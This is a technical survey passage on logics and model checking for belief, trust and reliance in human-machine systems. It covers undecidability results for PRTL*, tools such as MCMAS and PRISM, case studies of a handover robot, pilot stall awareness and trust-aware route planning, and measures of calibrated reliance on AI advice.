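Perfect recall makes the problem undecidable for teams whose members observe different things. Catalin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved this in 2011 using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They translated the question of whether a Turing machine runs for ever, which no algorithm can decide for every machine, into the question of whether a team has a successful strategy. A single agent could plan with the sets of possible states described above, but in a team each member's best action depends on what the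 others have seen and on what they expect in turn. No finite summary of this is always enough.

Actual trust, as Akintunde and colleagues define it, avoids these difficulties because it covers a single step and does not require the group to know which action will work. A multi-step version would be undecidable if it required strategies that a team with perfect recall could follow given what its members know.

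### Where probability makes the problem undecidable

When every transition in a model has a fixed probability, an algorithm can check PCTL formulas, which describe the probabilities of events, in polynomial time by solving linear equations. Checking becomes a problem when an agent with perfect recall has degrees of belief.

Suppose a clerk does not know whether a delivery vehicle completes 90% of its trips or only 50%, and at first considers both equally likely. Each successful trip multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% figure by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Her degree of belief in it is about 0.85 after three successes and about 0.91 after four. She never rules out either figure, so the set of possibilities stays the same while the probabilities keep changing. A search through probability distributions may therefore never repeat itself, as a search through sets of states eventually must.

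Van der Meyden and Patra prove that the problem is undecidable even for very simple formulas about one agent's probabilities, if the agent has perfect recall and the temporal operators have no time limit. Huang and colleagues use probabilistic automata to prove the corresponding result for PRTL*. A probabilistic automaton reads a word letter by letter, and each letter determines the probabilities of the automaton's possible next states. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and every threshold ε, whether some word leads to an accepting state with probability at least ε.

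To use this fact, Huang and colleagues turn the automaton into a system with one agent. The system picks letters at random, and the agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state. After each word, the agent's degree of belief that the automaton is in an accepting state equals the probability that this word leads to one. The following formula is therefore true exactly when a suitable word exists:

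E F B≥ε [accepting]

An algorithm that could check all such formulas would also solve the problem about automata, which is impossible.

Checking a PRTL* formula normally starts with synthesis, which generates the agents' intentions from their guards. Synthesis is also undecidable. The proof uses the same belief as the guard of an intention, so the agent can adopt the intention only after a suitable word. Both results hold even for formulas about only one agent's beliefs.

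Some difficulties remain even without perfect recall. Van der Meyden and Patra also consider agents that know only the time and their current observation. Some questions about these agents' probabilities depend on the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. The problem dates from the 1930s and was unsolved when they wrote. Checking formulas that add and multiply probabilities from different times is undecidable. They want to compare probabilities across time for uses such as computer security, where a designer may need to show that an eavesdropper's probability for a password is the same after an exchange as before it.

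A cruder measure of belief avoids the problem. Raimondi describes work by Chen and colleagues (2015) in which the degree of belief in φ is the proportion of indistinguishable states where φ is true. An algorithm can count these states, but the measure gives a rare failure the same weight as normal operation. If the clerk's display reads "full" in one state with a charged battery and one with a flat battery, her degree of belief that the battery is charged is 1/2, however rarely the display is wrong.

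### The parts of PRTL* that remain checkable

Huang and colleagues identify three fragments with algorithms:

| Fragment | Complexity | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | PSPACE-hard, and solvable in exponential time | "always", "eventually" and "until" without a deadline; X without P, A or E directly in front; unlimited nesting of belief and trust |
| PRTL*₁ | PSPACE-complete | intentions guarded by beliefs; beliefs or trust of more than one agent; nested beliefs or trust; belief or trust inside P; an unlimited number of belief and trust operators; some gradual changes of belief |
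| PQRTL*₁ | polynomial time | intentions guarded by beliefs; all formulas except those stating that, once ψ is true, an agent will with some probability become certain of ψ or fully trust another agent on it |

**BPRTL\*** is the only one of the three that includes synthesis. It can express nested attitudes, such as Bob's belief about Alice's trust in him, and it covers the one-round trust game. Each formula depends on only a fixed number of future steps, so the algorithm can store each agent's complete observation history in the state and then proceed much as for PCTL. But with ten possible observations per step, there are a million histories after six steps and a trillion after twelve. The fragment can be extended to deadlines, such as "within ten deliveries the clerk's trust will reach 0.9", but it cannot express that the clerk's trust will never again fall below 0.5.

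**PRTL\*₁** allows such long-run claims, but it restricts the model. Along any run, a belief or trust formula must have the same truth value whenever the agent assigns positive probability to the same states. The clerk's model can break this rule because "she believes with probability at least 0.9 that the vehicle is the better kind" is false after three successes and true after four, although she assigns positive probability to the same states both times. The fragment also excludes agents like Bob, who shares only if he is sufficiently confident about Alice.

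**PQRTL\*₁** suits the status light, because it requires ψ to remain true once it has become true, and the gripper's fault is permanent:

G (fault → P≥0.99 [F B_person≥1 [fault]])

The formula is true if, whenever there is a fault, the person will become certain of it with probability at least 0.99. The algorithm runs two copies of the system that always produce the same observations, one with a fault and one without. It looks for regions that the copies never leave and where every sequence of observations is equally probable in both. The person cannot tell the copies apart there, so the probability of ending up in such a region must be at most 0.01.

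This test appears to check for certainty in the limit. For example, if a noisy light is red at 90% of steps after a fault and at 10% otherwise, the observations have different probabilities in the two copies, so the system passes. But any finite sequence of colours could have come from either copy, so the person's belief approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The formula is therefore false under the definition of the belief operator.

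None of the fragments fully covers a degree of trust that rises and falls with experience over an unlimited period. A designer who wants to verify claims about such trust must set a time limit, round the degrees of trust to a few levels, or assume that people forget old observations.

### What the tools accept

| Tool | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | CTL with individual and group knowledge; ATL | agents remember only what their local states contain |
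| MCK | CTL* with knowledge | perfect recall only for some patterns of formulas |
| NuSMV | CTL and LTL | knowledge and trust need translation first |
| PRISM-games | probabilities and strategies in stochastic games | no operators for one agent's beliefs about another |
| AJPF | LTL with the beliefs, goals and intentions of a BDI program | needs a program in a supported agent language |

An MCMAS input file describes an interpreted system and lists the formulas to check. Drawel and colleagues extended this input language with trust relations for TCTL. Akintunde and colleagues report that NuSMV then checks the CTL translation.

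PRISM-games checks formulas of rPATL, which extends ATL with probabilities and rewards. It uses algorithms that Simaitis developed and analysed in a doctoral thesis. A modeller can still include trust as a number. In a case study published with PRISM, users share network services, and the trust level falls by one or two points, or resets, when a user does not pay. The number takes finitely many values, so the problem stays decidable, but the modeller has to decide in advance how each event changes the number.

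AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) works on the agent program itself and explores all its possible executions. To evaluate "the robot believes that the gripper works", it looks in the program's belief base, which takes little more computation than evaluating an atomic proposition. AJPF is slow compared with checkers that use an abstract model, because it runs the program, and one step of the agent's reasoning takes many steps of Java code.

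PRTL* appears to have no public model checker. In 2019 Huang and colleagues called building one the natural next step and planned to start with BPRTL*, because the restrictions on the other two fragments make them less practical. An undated University of Oxford list of student projects, *Quantitative/Probabilistic Modelling, Verification and Synthesis*, includes implementing a simplified algorithm as a topic. An Oxford doctoral thesis deposited in 2022, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, produced software for a related model of trust. This software seems to be the library documented in npm's *webppl cognitive agents*. The library simulates agents and infers their characteristics from data, but it is not a model checker.

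AI systems of late 2026 can write long proofs that a computer can verify. This reduces the work of proving theorems about these logics, such as the correctness of a checking algorithm, and may help determine whether individual PRTL* formulas hold. But the undecidability results apply to AI systems as to any other program, so no AI system can check every formula. A proof also doesn't make the model more accurate, and in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider people much harder to model than machines.

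## What has been verified about people working with machines?

Studies that verify claims about people and machines represent the person in one of two ways. Some use operators for knowledge and belief. Others use plain temporal logic and store whatever matters about the person, such as attention or trust, in ordinary model variables. A study of a robot that hands objects to people took the second approach and also compared the model checker's result with an experiment on people.

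### Handing over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body that helps a person assemble a table. The person activates the robot, which picks up a table leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person answers, then pulls gently on the leg while looking at it. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg (gaze), has a hand on it (location) and is taking its weight (pressure).

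The main requirement concerned the success rate. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory. The factory version is a plain probabilistic formula:

P≥0.95 [F handover successful]

Webster and colleagues wrote the model for the model checker PRISM. The modelled person has no beliefs, goals or intentions and follows a fixed script of activating the robot, answering it, then looking, reaching and pulling correctly. The model includes a probability that the person becomes bored or distracted, but Webster and colleagues set it to zero because they were interested in the robot's reliability.

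They then estimated the success rate in three ways, and revised the simulator and the model when the answers disagreed.

| Stage | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy guessed at 95% | model checking | 99.9995% |
| First simulations | simulation | 80% (80 of 100) |
| Ten volunteers, ten handovers each | experiment | 88% (88 of 100) |
| Simulator adjusted to the experiment | simulation | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
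| Measured sensor errors added to the model | model checking | 99.9995% |
| Only one reading per sensor | model checking | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added | model checking | 88.2% |
| Software crashes added | model checking | 88.0% |

The first model was too optimistic for two reasons. It left out the possibility that the robot drops the leg, which Webster and colleagues noticed only when they watched the simulations. The simulator exaggerated this problem, since the real robot dropped the object in only 3 of 100 trials without a person. The model also let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds until all three were positive, so an occasional wrong reading hardly mattered. This second error remained even after they added the measured sensor errors to the model, because they had measured how often a sensor failed per handover, but the model applied that rate to every reading.

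In the experiment, the robot dropped the object twice. Three handovers failed because the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object, and seven because the robot did not register the volunteer's pull, which was gentler than usual in all seven cases. Webster and colleagues therefore lowered the weakest pull in the simulator from 5 newtons to 1. Because the simulator ran more handovers, it also revealed a crash in the robot's control software that had not occurred in the experiment.

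The final agreement shows that the model accounts for the failures seen in the experiment, but not that it would predict the results of a new one. The model's 88.0% is the product of four success rates: 91/98 for the pressure sensor, 95/98 for the location sensor, 0.98 for the grip and 0.998 for the software. The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the model is supposed to match. With 100 handovers, the true rate could also lie between about 80% and 93%. Even so, the comparison changed the verdict. The first model met both the laboratory and factory requirements, but the corrected one meets only the laboratory requirement.

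The volunteers were also unusually well prepared. Eight of the ten worked or studied in robotics, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row.

### When is the person ready?

Two further requirements were that the robot shall hand over the object if the person is ready, and shall not do so if the person is not ready. The first held in all 446 simulations that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 handovers with volunteers. The reason was a difference in definition. The simulation counted the person as ready when the *sensors* reported it, whereas the experimenters judged readiness by watching the person. With a belief operator for the robot, these are two different formulas:

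- G (ready → F release): whenever the person is ready, the robot eventually releases the object.
- G (B_robot ready → F release): whenever the robot believes that the person is ready, it eventually releases the object.

The simulation tested the second formula and the experiment tested the first. The PRISM model could represent the difference between them without a belief operator because it had separate variables for the person's gaze and the sensor's reading. For a single agent with simple sensors, the operator mainly helps whoever writes the requirement see the choice between the two formulas.

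The requirement about a person who is not ready is the more important one for safety, but the evidence for it is weak because none of the three methods tested the robot with a person who really was not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the requirement holds, but the modelled person always does the right thing, and Webster and colleagues had set the rate of false positive readings to zero because they had observed none. The requirement also held in 53 simulations, but the simulated person behaved correctly in those too, and only the sensor readings indicated otherwise. All the volunteers were ready every time, so the experiment did not test the requirement.

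A knowledge operator would not have exposed this gap. If the model contains only cooperative people, the robot counts as knowing that the person is ready even with its sensors switched off. The operator could expose the gap only if the model also included people who look away or let go.

Other requirements were beyond the formal model altogether, since it contained no distances or speeds. In the experiment, the robot's hand stayed below 250 millimetres per second near the person in all 90 handovers with usable data. However, the robot broke a separate speed limit, which was supposed to apply at the start, in 20 of 98 handovers. (The paper's text gives 78, which is the number that passed according to its table.)

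### Pilots who do not recognise a stall

The handover study concerned what the machine could tell about the person. Researchers have used belief operators to study the reverse, which is what pilots can tell about the machine. Their standard example is Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

*Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents* (Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, 2014) added degrees of belief to a temporal logic of knowledge. An algorithm derives these degrees from the possible executions of the system, so the modeller does not have to supply them. According to Wang and Pinto, the analysis reproduced the accident investigation's conclusion that the pilots did not believe any of the signals on the cockpit displays just before the crash. (They attribute this conclusion to the American investigators, but the report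 was by the French agency, the BEA.) This is limited support for the method, because the modellers knew the conclusion in advance.

Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2016), in *A computationally grounded, weighted doxastic logic*, developed the approach further and applied it to the situational awareness of pilots in an aircraft with several automated components. Situational awareness here means being able to work out the true state of a system from one's current beliefs. Raimondi gives the formula for a lack of it:

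EF (stall ∧ B_pilot<0.05 stall)

The formula means that the system can reach a state in which the aircraft is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5%. This state is dangerous, so the designer wants the formula to be false. If it is true, a model checker can show how the system reaches that state while the cockpit is still being designed.

A designer could instead use the plain temporal formula EF (stall ∧ ¬warning), which is true if the aircraft can stall without a particular warning. But this requires knowing beforehand which display might mislead the pilot. The belief formula covers every combination of displays, since the model checker finds all the states that look the same to the pilot. A knowledge formula, EF (stall ∧ ¬K_pilot stall), would also cover every combination, but it would be true if the aircraft could stall while the pilot had the slightest room for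 doubt. The belief formula's threshold limits the search to stalls that the pilot has reason to dismiss.

Raimondi calls the 5% limit arbitrary and says it can be changed. Measuring belief as a proportion of indistinguishable states is a bigger problem. Suppose 15 states look the same to the pilot and the aircraft is stalling in one of them. The pilot's degree of belief is 1/15, or 6.7%, which is above the limit. Now suppose the modeller adds a detail that the pilot cannot see, with two possible values in normal flight but only one in a stall. The 14 normal states become 28, and the degree of belief falls to 1/29, or 3.4%. The formula is now true, although neither the pilot nor the displays have changed.

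The measure also reflects the information available to the pilot, not how the pilot interprets it. If the stall warning in the model is never wrong, a pilot who hears it believes it to degree 1, so the logic cannot describe a pilot who hears such a warning and dismisses it. To represent pilots who disbelieve their displays, the model must contain enough states in which the displays are wrong.

### Not knowing that one does not know

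Ahrenbach and Goodloe, in *Formal analysis of pilot error with agent safety logic*, analyse a kind of error that contributed to several aviation incidents. Their logic has operators for knowledge and belief, together with safety rules from a flight manual. As Wang and Pinto describe the error, the pilot does not know the state of the aircraft and also does not know that he doesn't know it. For a fact φ about the aircraft, this is:

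¬K φ ∧ ¬K ¬K φ

In S5 this formula is a contradiction because of negative introspection, the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. The same principle holds in interpreted systems, so MCMAS would report that no pilot can make this error, whatever the cockpit design.

A logic that describes the error cannot include this principle, as an example with two states shows. In state t the airspeed reading is right, and the pilot knows it because the instruments agree, so t is the only state he considers possible. In state s the reading is wrong, but he cannot rule out that he is in t. The accessibility relation therefore links s to t, but not t to s. In s the pilot does not know that the reading is right, since it is wrong. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he considers it possible that he is in t, where he has it.

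Ahrenbach and Goodloe's logic was formalised in Coq, a proof assistant that helps a person construct a proof and checks each step. Because a person must construct the proof, the method is better suited to explaining an error than to searching a cockpit design for possible errors. In an extended version of the logic, one can infer from an unsafe action which safety-critical information the pilot must have lacked. This inference holds only if a pilot with that information would have acted safely, so it does not cover pilots who knowingly take the risk or who make a slip.

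In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues also work backwards from the crew's behaviour on flight 447. They assume that people change their beliefs as little as possible when they receive new information, and compute sequences of mental states that could explain what the crew did. They then search these sequences for logical patterns that correspond to cognitive biases. This method allows for the possibility that the pilots reasoned badly, whereas the 5% formula covers only whether they had enough information. But the crew's actions alone may not determine which of the possible explanations is right.

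### Planning around a driver's trust

Yu and colleagues include trust in the requirement itself. They used a temporal formula to generate a plan, which is called synthesis, rather than to verify an existing system. In their example, a self-driving car has to choose a route through a town with 12 intersections, where it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The person in the driving seat can take over at any of these incidents, and is more likely to do so when their trust in the car is low.

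The person's trust is a number from 1 to 7 that the car cannot observe. Trust changes depending on the type of incident, whether the person takes over and whether the car handles the incident. The probabilities of these changes come from an earlier online study with 100 participants. The car keeps a probability distribution over the seven levels and updates it after every incident.

The route must take the car to three intersections in a given order. The person's trust must never fall below 2, and at the last intersection there must be a probability of at least 0.5 that it is 6 or 7. With slightly simplified names, the formula is:

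¬low U F (stop1 ∧ F (stop2 ∧ F (stop3 ∧ high)))

Here "low" and "high" are statements about the car's probability distribution. The logic adds such statements to plain temporal logic, whose atomic propositions describe the state itself. The belief is the car's, and the model does not represent what the person believes about the car. It treats trust only as a hidden variable, so it does not distinguish a lack of trust in the car's ability from a lack of trust in its willingness, as the two trust operators of PRTL* do.

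The formula does not express the requirement about low trust. An "until" formula is true immediately if its right-hand side is already true. The right-hand side here begins with F, "eventually", so it is true from the start of any run on which the car completes the route with high trust at the end. The condition ¬low never has to hold. This version would enforce it:

¬low U (stop1 ∧ (¬low U (stop2 ∧ (¬low U (stop3 ∧ high)))))

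The definition of "low" would also need correcting. As published, it holds only if the probability that trust is at level 1 is *greater* than 1, which is impossible. Taken literally, the formula requires only that the car visits the three intersections in order and that trust is probably high at the end.

The planner calculated that the best plans would satisfy the formulas with a probability of 0.84 on one route and 0.73 on the other. Yu and colleagues tested the plans on 21 volunteers in a driving simulator, who recorded their trust by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. The drives met the requirements for 18 volunteers (86%) on one route and 17 (81%) on the other. These results are compatible with the predictions, but 21 drives per route are too few to confirm them precisely.

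The volunteers also travelled by the shortest routes, which the car chose without regard to trust. The success rate was 85% with the trust-aware plans and 77.5% with the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.60 and 4.39 respectively. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method performs better, but they report no significance test, and the percentages correspond to 34 and 31 successes out of 40, a difference of three drives. The percentages also do not quite fit the other results, in which 18 and 17 successes in 42 drives make 83%.

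The volunteers' reactions show how hard trust is to model. Seeing the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always increase their trust, and trust that had been low for a long time was difficult to restore. Some said they would have found the car more trustworthy if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. A model that records only whether the car succeeded or failed cannot represent this effect.

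### Beliefs without belief operators

Much of the formal work on pilots and automation represents mistaken beliefs without any special logic. It deals with mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what mode the machine is in. A pilot might think, for example, that the autopilot is holding the altitude when it is in fact descending. Some researchers build a second state machine for what the operator thinks, run it alongside the model of the real machine, and look for a point where the two differ. The requirement can then be a plain temporal formula:

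AG (assumed mode = actual mode)

This has some advantages over a belief operator. The assumed mode can be wrong, the modelled human operator is not logically omniscient, and an ordinary model checker can test the formula.

The drawback of representing the assumed mode as a variable is that the modeller has to specify how it changes after every event, whereas with knowledge operators the accessibility relation follows from what the person can see and remember. Nested beliefs are also awkward, since "the copilot thinks that the pilot thinks the autopilot is descending" needs another variable with its own rules. Wang and Pinto mention a proposal to build the operator's mental model from questionnaires and refine it step by step, but they regard getting an accurate model from a real person as an unsolved problem.

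A belief or knowledge operator is therefore most useful when many displays might mislead someone, or when several people reason about one another. In the handover task, with one person and three sensors, ordinary variables were enough.

### How common are the cognitive logics?

Logics of knowledge and belief are rare in work on human operators. Wang and Pinto's 2023 survey calls the literature on operators' knowledge and belief "very limited". Its table of formal models has 12 entries, some of which cover several papers. Three entries can represent what people know or believe: the two pilot logics and a model of how information flows between several operators. The only entry that handles probabilities is not one of these three. None of the formal models is about trust, which appears only in the survey's table of simulation models. Simulation models can be run to make predictions but do not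 yield proofs.

Wang and Pinto suggest several reasons: experts in aviation or human factors lack modelling tools they find intuitive, few verification programs support both time and knowledge, and logical omniscience is unrealistic for people. Raimondi adds that temporal logic has an obvious connection to software, since each path through the model is a possible execution of the program. Engineers have no equally obvious way to obtain an accessibility relation. His examples of successful uses of knowledge operators include authentication protocols, web services and a confidential conference management system. The agents in these cases are mostly programs, so their local states are easier to specify than a pilot's.

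*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) reviews linear temporal logic, versions for continuous signals and deadlines, and probabilistic and branching logics. It does not discuss operators for a person's beliefs, intentions or trust. Some of the logics refer to "belief", but this means a robot's uncertainty about matters such as its own position. People appear as sources of uncertainty, opponents in a worst-case analysis, collaborators or agents with uncertain behaviour. Some methods leave the person out of the model and rely on their feedback instead. The review covers planning and control, not all work on verification, but it suggests that logics of belief, intention and trust have had little influence on mainstream robotics.

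Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, found "very few examples" of formal specifications for interaction between people and robots. Their examples include social norms written in linear temporal logic, handovers specified in a logic for continuous signals, and an assisted-living scenario modelled for PRISM. They list how to specify trust as an open question. In their view, a robot must look safe as well as be safe, which may require a larger safety margin than the physical danger alone justifies. When a person and a robot share control, the robot also has to judge how far to trust the person, based on their ability to do the task and their current state, such as how tired they are.

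Kress-Gazit and colleagues also point out that people become less cautious with a machine as they get used to it. They cut corners and keep less distance from obstacles. A model of the person that is accurate on the first day may therefore be wrong a month later, and a verification result that depends on it would no longer apply.

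## Can the logics say that a person relies on a machine as much as they should?

Huang and colleagues designed PRTL* partly to help people decide how much they should rely on autonomous systems. They cite a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, which they attribute to the driver's over-reliance. PRTL* has one operator for what a person believes and another for the actual probability of an event, so a formula can express that someone expects too much of a machine on a particular occasion. However, reliance that is right on average can look wrong on every occasion, and PRTL* has no operator that averages over the partners or machines a person might meet.

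### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an act, such as leaving the autopilot on. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to acts if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Trustworthiness is a fact about the machine, namely how well it can do the task.

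People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They also define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and functional specificity as whether trust attaches to the right function or mode of the machine. Suppose 90% of a depot's delivery vehicles complete their trips, and a clerk is 90% confident that each one will, whatever its charge display shows. Her trust matches the fleet's record but has poor resolution,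 because she trusts a vehicle with an empty battery as much as one with a full battery.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants. A single decision to rely is usually a yes or a no, so the degree of reliance needs another measure, such as the share of cases in which the person relies on the system.

### Measuring reliance by what it costs

Studies of AI advice usually call reliance appropriate if the person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this definition leads to contradictions. A person who does better with an AI system's help than without it, but worse than the system alone, seems to rely on it too little. Yet in several experiments most of the losses came from accepting the system's mistakes, which the usual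 definition counts as relying on it too much.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they adopt the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and always picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

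Suppose a clerk and an AI system disagree about whether the parcel in each of 100 photographs is damaged, so exactly one of them is right each time.

| Photographs | AI right | Clerk right | Ideal decision-maker follows the AI | Clerk follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clear | 45 | 5 | 50 times | 40 times |
| 50 blurred | 15 | 35 | never | 20 times |

Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, and the ideal decision-maker gets 80. The clerk can expect 64 if she chooses at random within each kind of photograph. She follows the AI 60% of the time when 50% would be best, so she over-relies on it.

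To measure the effect of this, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result anyone with her reliance level could achieve. A decision-maker who had to follow the AI 60 times would do best to follow it on all the clear photographs and only 10 of the blurred ones, and would get 76 right. Of the clerk's 16 lost answers, then, 4 come from following the AI too often (reliance loss) and 12 from following it on the wrong photographs (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 20 answers that the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the clerk and the AI working alone, which gives 0.2 and 0.6.

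Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so simply persuading them to trust it less would hardly have helped. The main analysis overstates how much better the participants could have done, because its ideal decision-maker in effect knows who was right in each recorded case. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with a more cautious benchmark.

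In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by using both judgments. Telling participants the AI's accuracy helped them more than highlighting the words behind its prediction. Their reliance loss was about the same with either kind of help, but knowing the accuracy made them better at judging when to follow the AI.

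### A formula for expecting too much

Huang and colleagues give no formula for overtrust or over-reliance, but their operators are enough to construct one. For a person A, an outcome ψ, a threshold q and a margin m, overtrust can be written as:

B_A≥q [ψ] ∧ P<q−m [ψ]

The formula is true when A believes with probability at least q that ψ will come about, but the actual probability of ψ is less than q − m. With q = 0.9 and m = 0.1, it is true of a clerk who is at least 90% sure that a delivery will succeed when its chance of success is below 80%.

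This formula describes an attitude. For over-reliance, it needs a third part, an atomic proposition that is true when A has handed over the task:

relies_A ∧ B_A≥q [ψ] ∧ P<q−m [ψ]

The trust operators can express what kind of mistake A is making. The formula for overtrust in a machine's ability is CT_A,B≥q [ψ] ∧ ¬C_B P≥q−m [ψ]. It means that A has competence trust of at least q in B, but no legal intention of B's would give ψ a probability of even q − m. The formula holds for a clerk who sees "full" on the display of a vehicle with a flat battery.

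Every threshold in these formulas is a constant that the modeller must choose in advance. PRTL* cannot directly express that A's belief exceeds the actual probability by more than 0.1, whatever the two values are, so the modeller has to approximate this with a grid of thresholds. With m = 0.1 and values of q from 0.15 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the grid gives 18 overtrust formulas. At least one of them is true whenever the belief is more than 0.15 too high, and none is true if it is at most 0.1 too high. Distrust needs another 18 formulas.

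This inconvenience would be easy to remove. The operator for weak dependence already compares two expected values, so a similar operator could compare a belief with a probability.

A more serious restriction is that agents in PRTL* can be wrong only in their estimates of one another's goals and intentions, because they all share the model's probabilities for physical events and its initial distribution over states. Suppose the display wrongly reads "full" in 10% of cases, and the model treats this as a physical fault. The clerk then automatically allows for the fault correctly, and she cannot believe that the display is wrong only 1% of the time. That is the kind of belief that leads to over-reliance, and to represent it the modeller would have to model the fault as a goal or intention of the machine.

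### Why the formula fails one case at a time

Suppose 90% of the vehicles whose displays read "full" have a charged battery and will deliver, and the clerk is 90% sure of each. The vehicle now in front of her is one of the other 10%. Its chance of delivering is 0, so the overtrust formula is true of her, although nothing she could see would justify a lower estimate.

This happens in every run of the trust game, in which Alice decides whether to invest 10 dollars with Bob. If she invests, a Bob who is an investor always shares the proceeds and one who is an opportunist never does, so once he has formed his intention, the actual probability that he will share is 1 or 0. Suppose that 60% of the Bobs she might meet are investors, and that her belief that Bob will share is 0.6. Her belief is 0.4 too low with every investor, which counts as distrust under the grid of formulas, and 0.6 too high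 with every opportunist, which counts as overtrust, so she never trusts Bob as much as she should.

She could pass only if she knew which kind of Bob she was facing, so the formula tests whether she is informed rather than calibrated. The usual definition of appropriate reliance has the same flaw, since it counts accepting advice as a mistake whenever the advice turns out to be wrong, even if it was likely to be right.

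Evaluating the formula before Bob has a goal does not help, because the operator P holds goals and intentions fixed and so does not average over the Bobs whom Alice might meet. The published game includes Alice's estimate that half of all Bobs are investors, but not the true proportion. A modeller could add the 60% as the probability that Bob adopts the investor's goal, but this would not affect P. If the modeller instead used a different initial state for each kind of Bob, Alice would know the true proportions, because all agents share the initial distribution. PRTL* would also still require the formula to be true in each initial state separately.

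### Calibration as a property of many runs

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is not refuted by one dry day. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast. The same definition works for Alice. For every value b that her belief can take,

Pr(Bob shares | her belief that he will share is b) = b

The probability on the left covers all the runs in which she has this belief. If her belief is always 0.6 and 60% of Bobs share when she invests, she is calibrated, although she is never right about an individual Bob.

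Calibration alone does not make a belief useful. Another Alice, who can recognise an investor at a glance, has a belief of 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. She is also calibrated, and she will never lose her money. The two Alices differ in what Lee and See call resolution. This also has to be measured over many runs, for instance by comparing Alice's average belief when Bob shares with her average belief when he does not.

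No single run can satisfy or violate the condition, so calibration resembles a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs taken together. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic for such properties combines time, knowledge and counterfactual statements. One of their formulas requires that rejected job applicants always know of some change to their application that would have won them the offer. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check every formula of this logic on a finite model. Their proof translates the formulas into a first-order logic that can refer to several runs at once.

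An agent knows a fact only if it is true on all runs that have looked the same to the agent so far, so checking knowledge requires comparing runs. Checking calibration requires a similar comparison, but with each run weighted by its probability. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic has no such weights. A population with 60% investors and one with 6% can produce the same set of runs, so no property of the set alone can distinguish them.

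The remedy is therefore a logic that can describe probability distributions over runs. HyperPCTL, which Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, has formulas that can compare, add and multiply probabilities. It has no belief operator, so the modeller has to make each agent's degree of belief part of the model's states, rounded to one of a limited number of levels.

An ordinary probabilistic model checker is enough for one agent and one outcome, once the model contains those belief levels and the true proportions of investors and opportunists. The checker can calculate the probability that Alice reaches a given belief and Bob then shares, and the probability that she reaches that belief at all. The first probability divided by the second should equal her belief.

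The modeller must still decide which population to count. Suppose 90% of the Bobs at an investors' club share, and Alice can tell she is there. A belief of 0.6 may be right for Bobs in general, but it is too low at the club. If she cannot tell where she is, 0.6 may be the best estimate she can make.

### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose again that 60% of Bobs are investors who always share. Alice knows the 60%, but she thinks that an investor shares only 3/4 of the time. She therefore believes that Bob will share with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If she invests, she gets 20 dollars when he shares and nothing when he does not, so she expects 9 dollars. Withholding leaves her with 10. If she chooses the higher amount, she withholds, although investing is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 dollars on average. Her mistake costs her an average of 2 dollars per game.

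The size of the error in her belief says little about its cost. She should invest whenever the chance of sharing is above 0.5, so an error matters only if it puts her on the wrong side of that line:

| Bobs who share | Alice's belief | Error | Her choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.15 | withholds | 2 dollars |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 | invests | none |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.35 | invests | 6 dollars |
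| 52% | 0.48 | 0.04 | withholds | 0.40 dollars |

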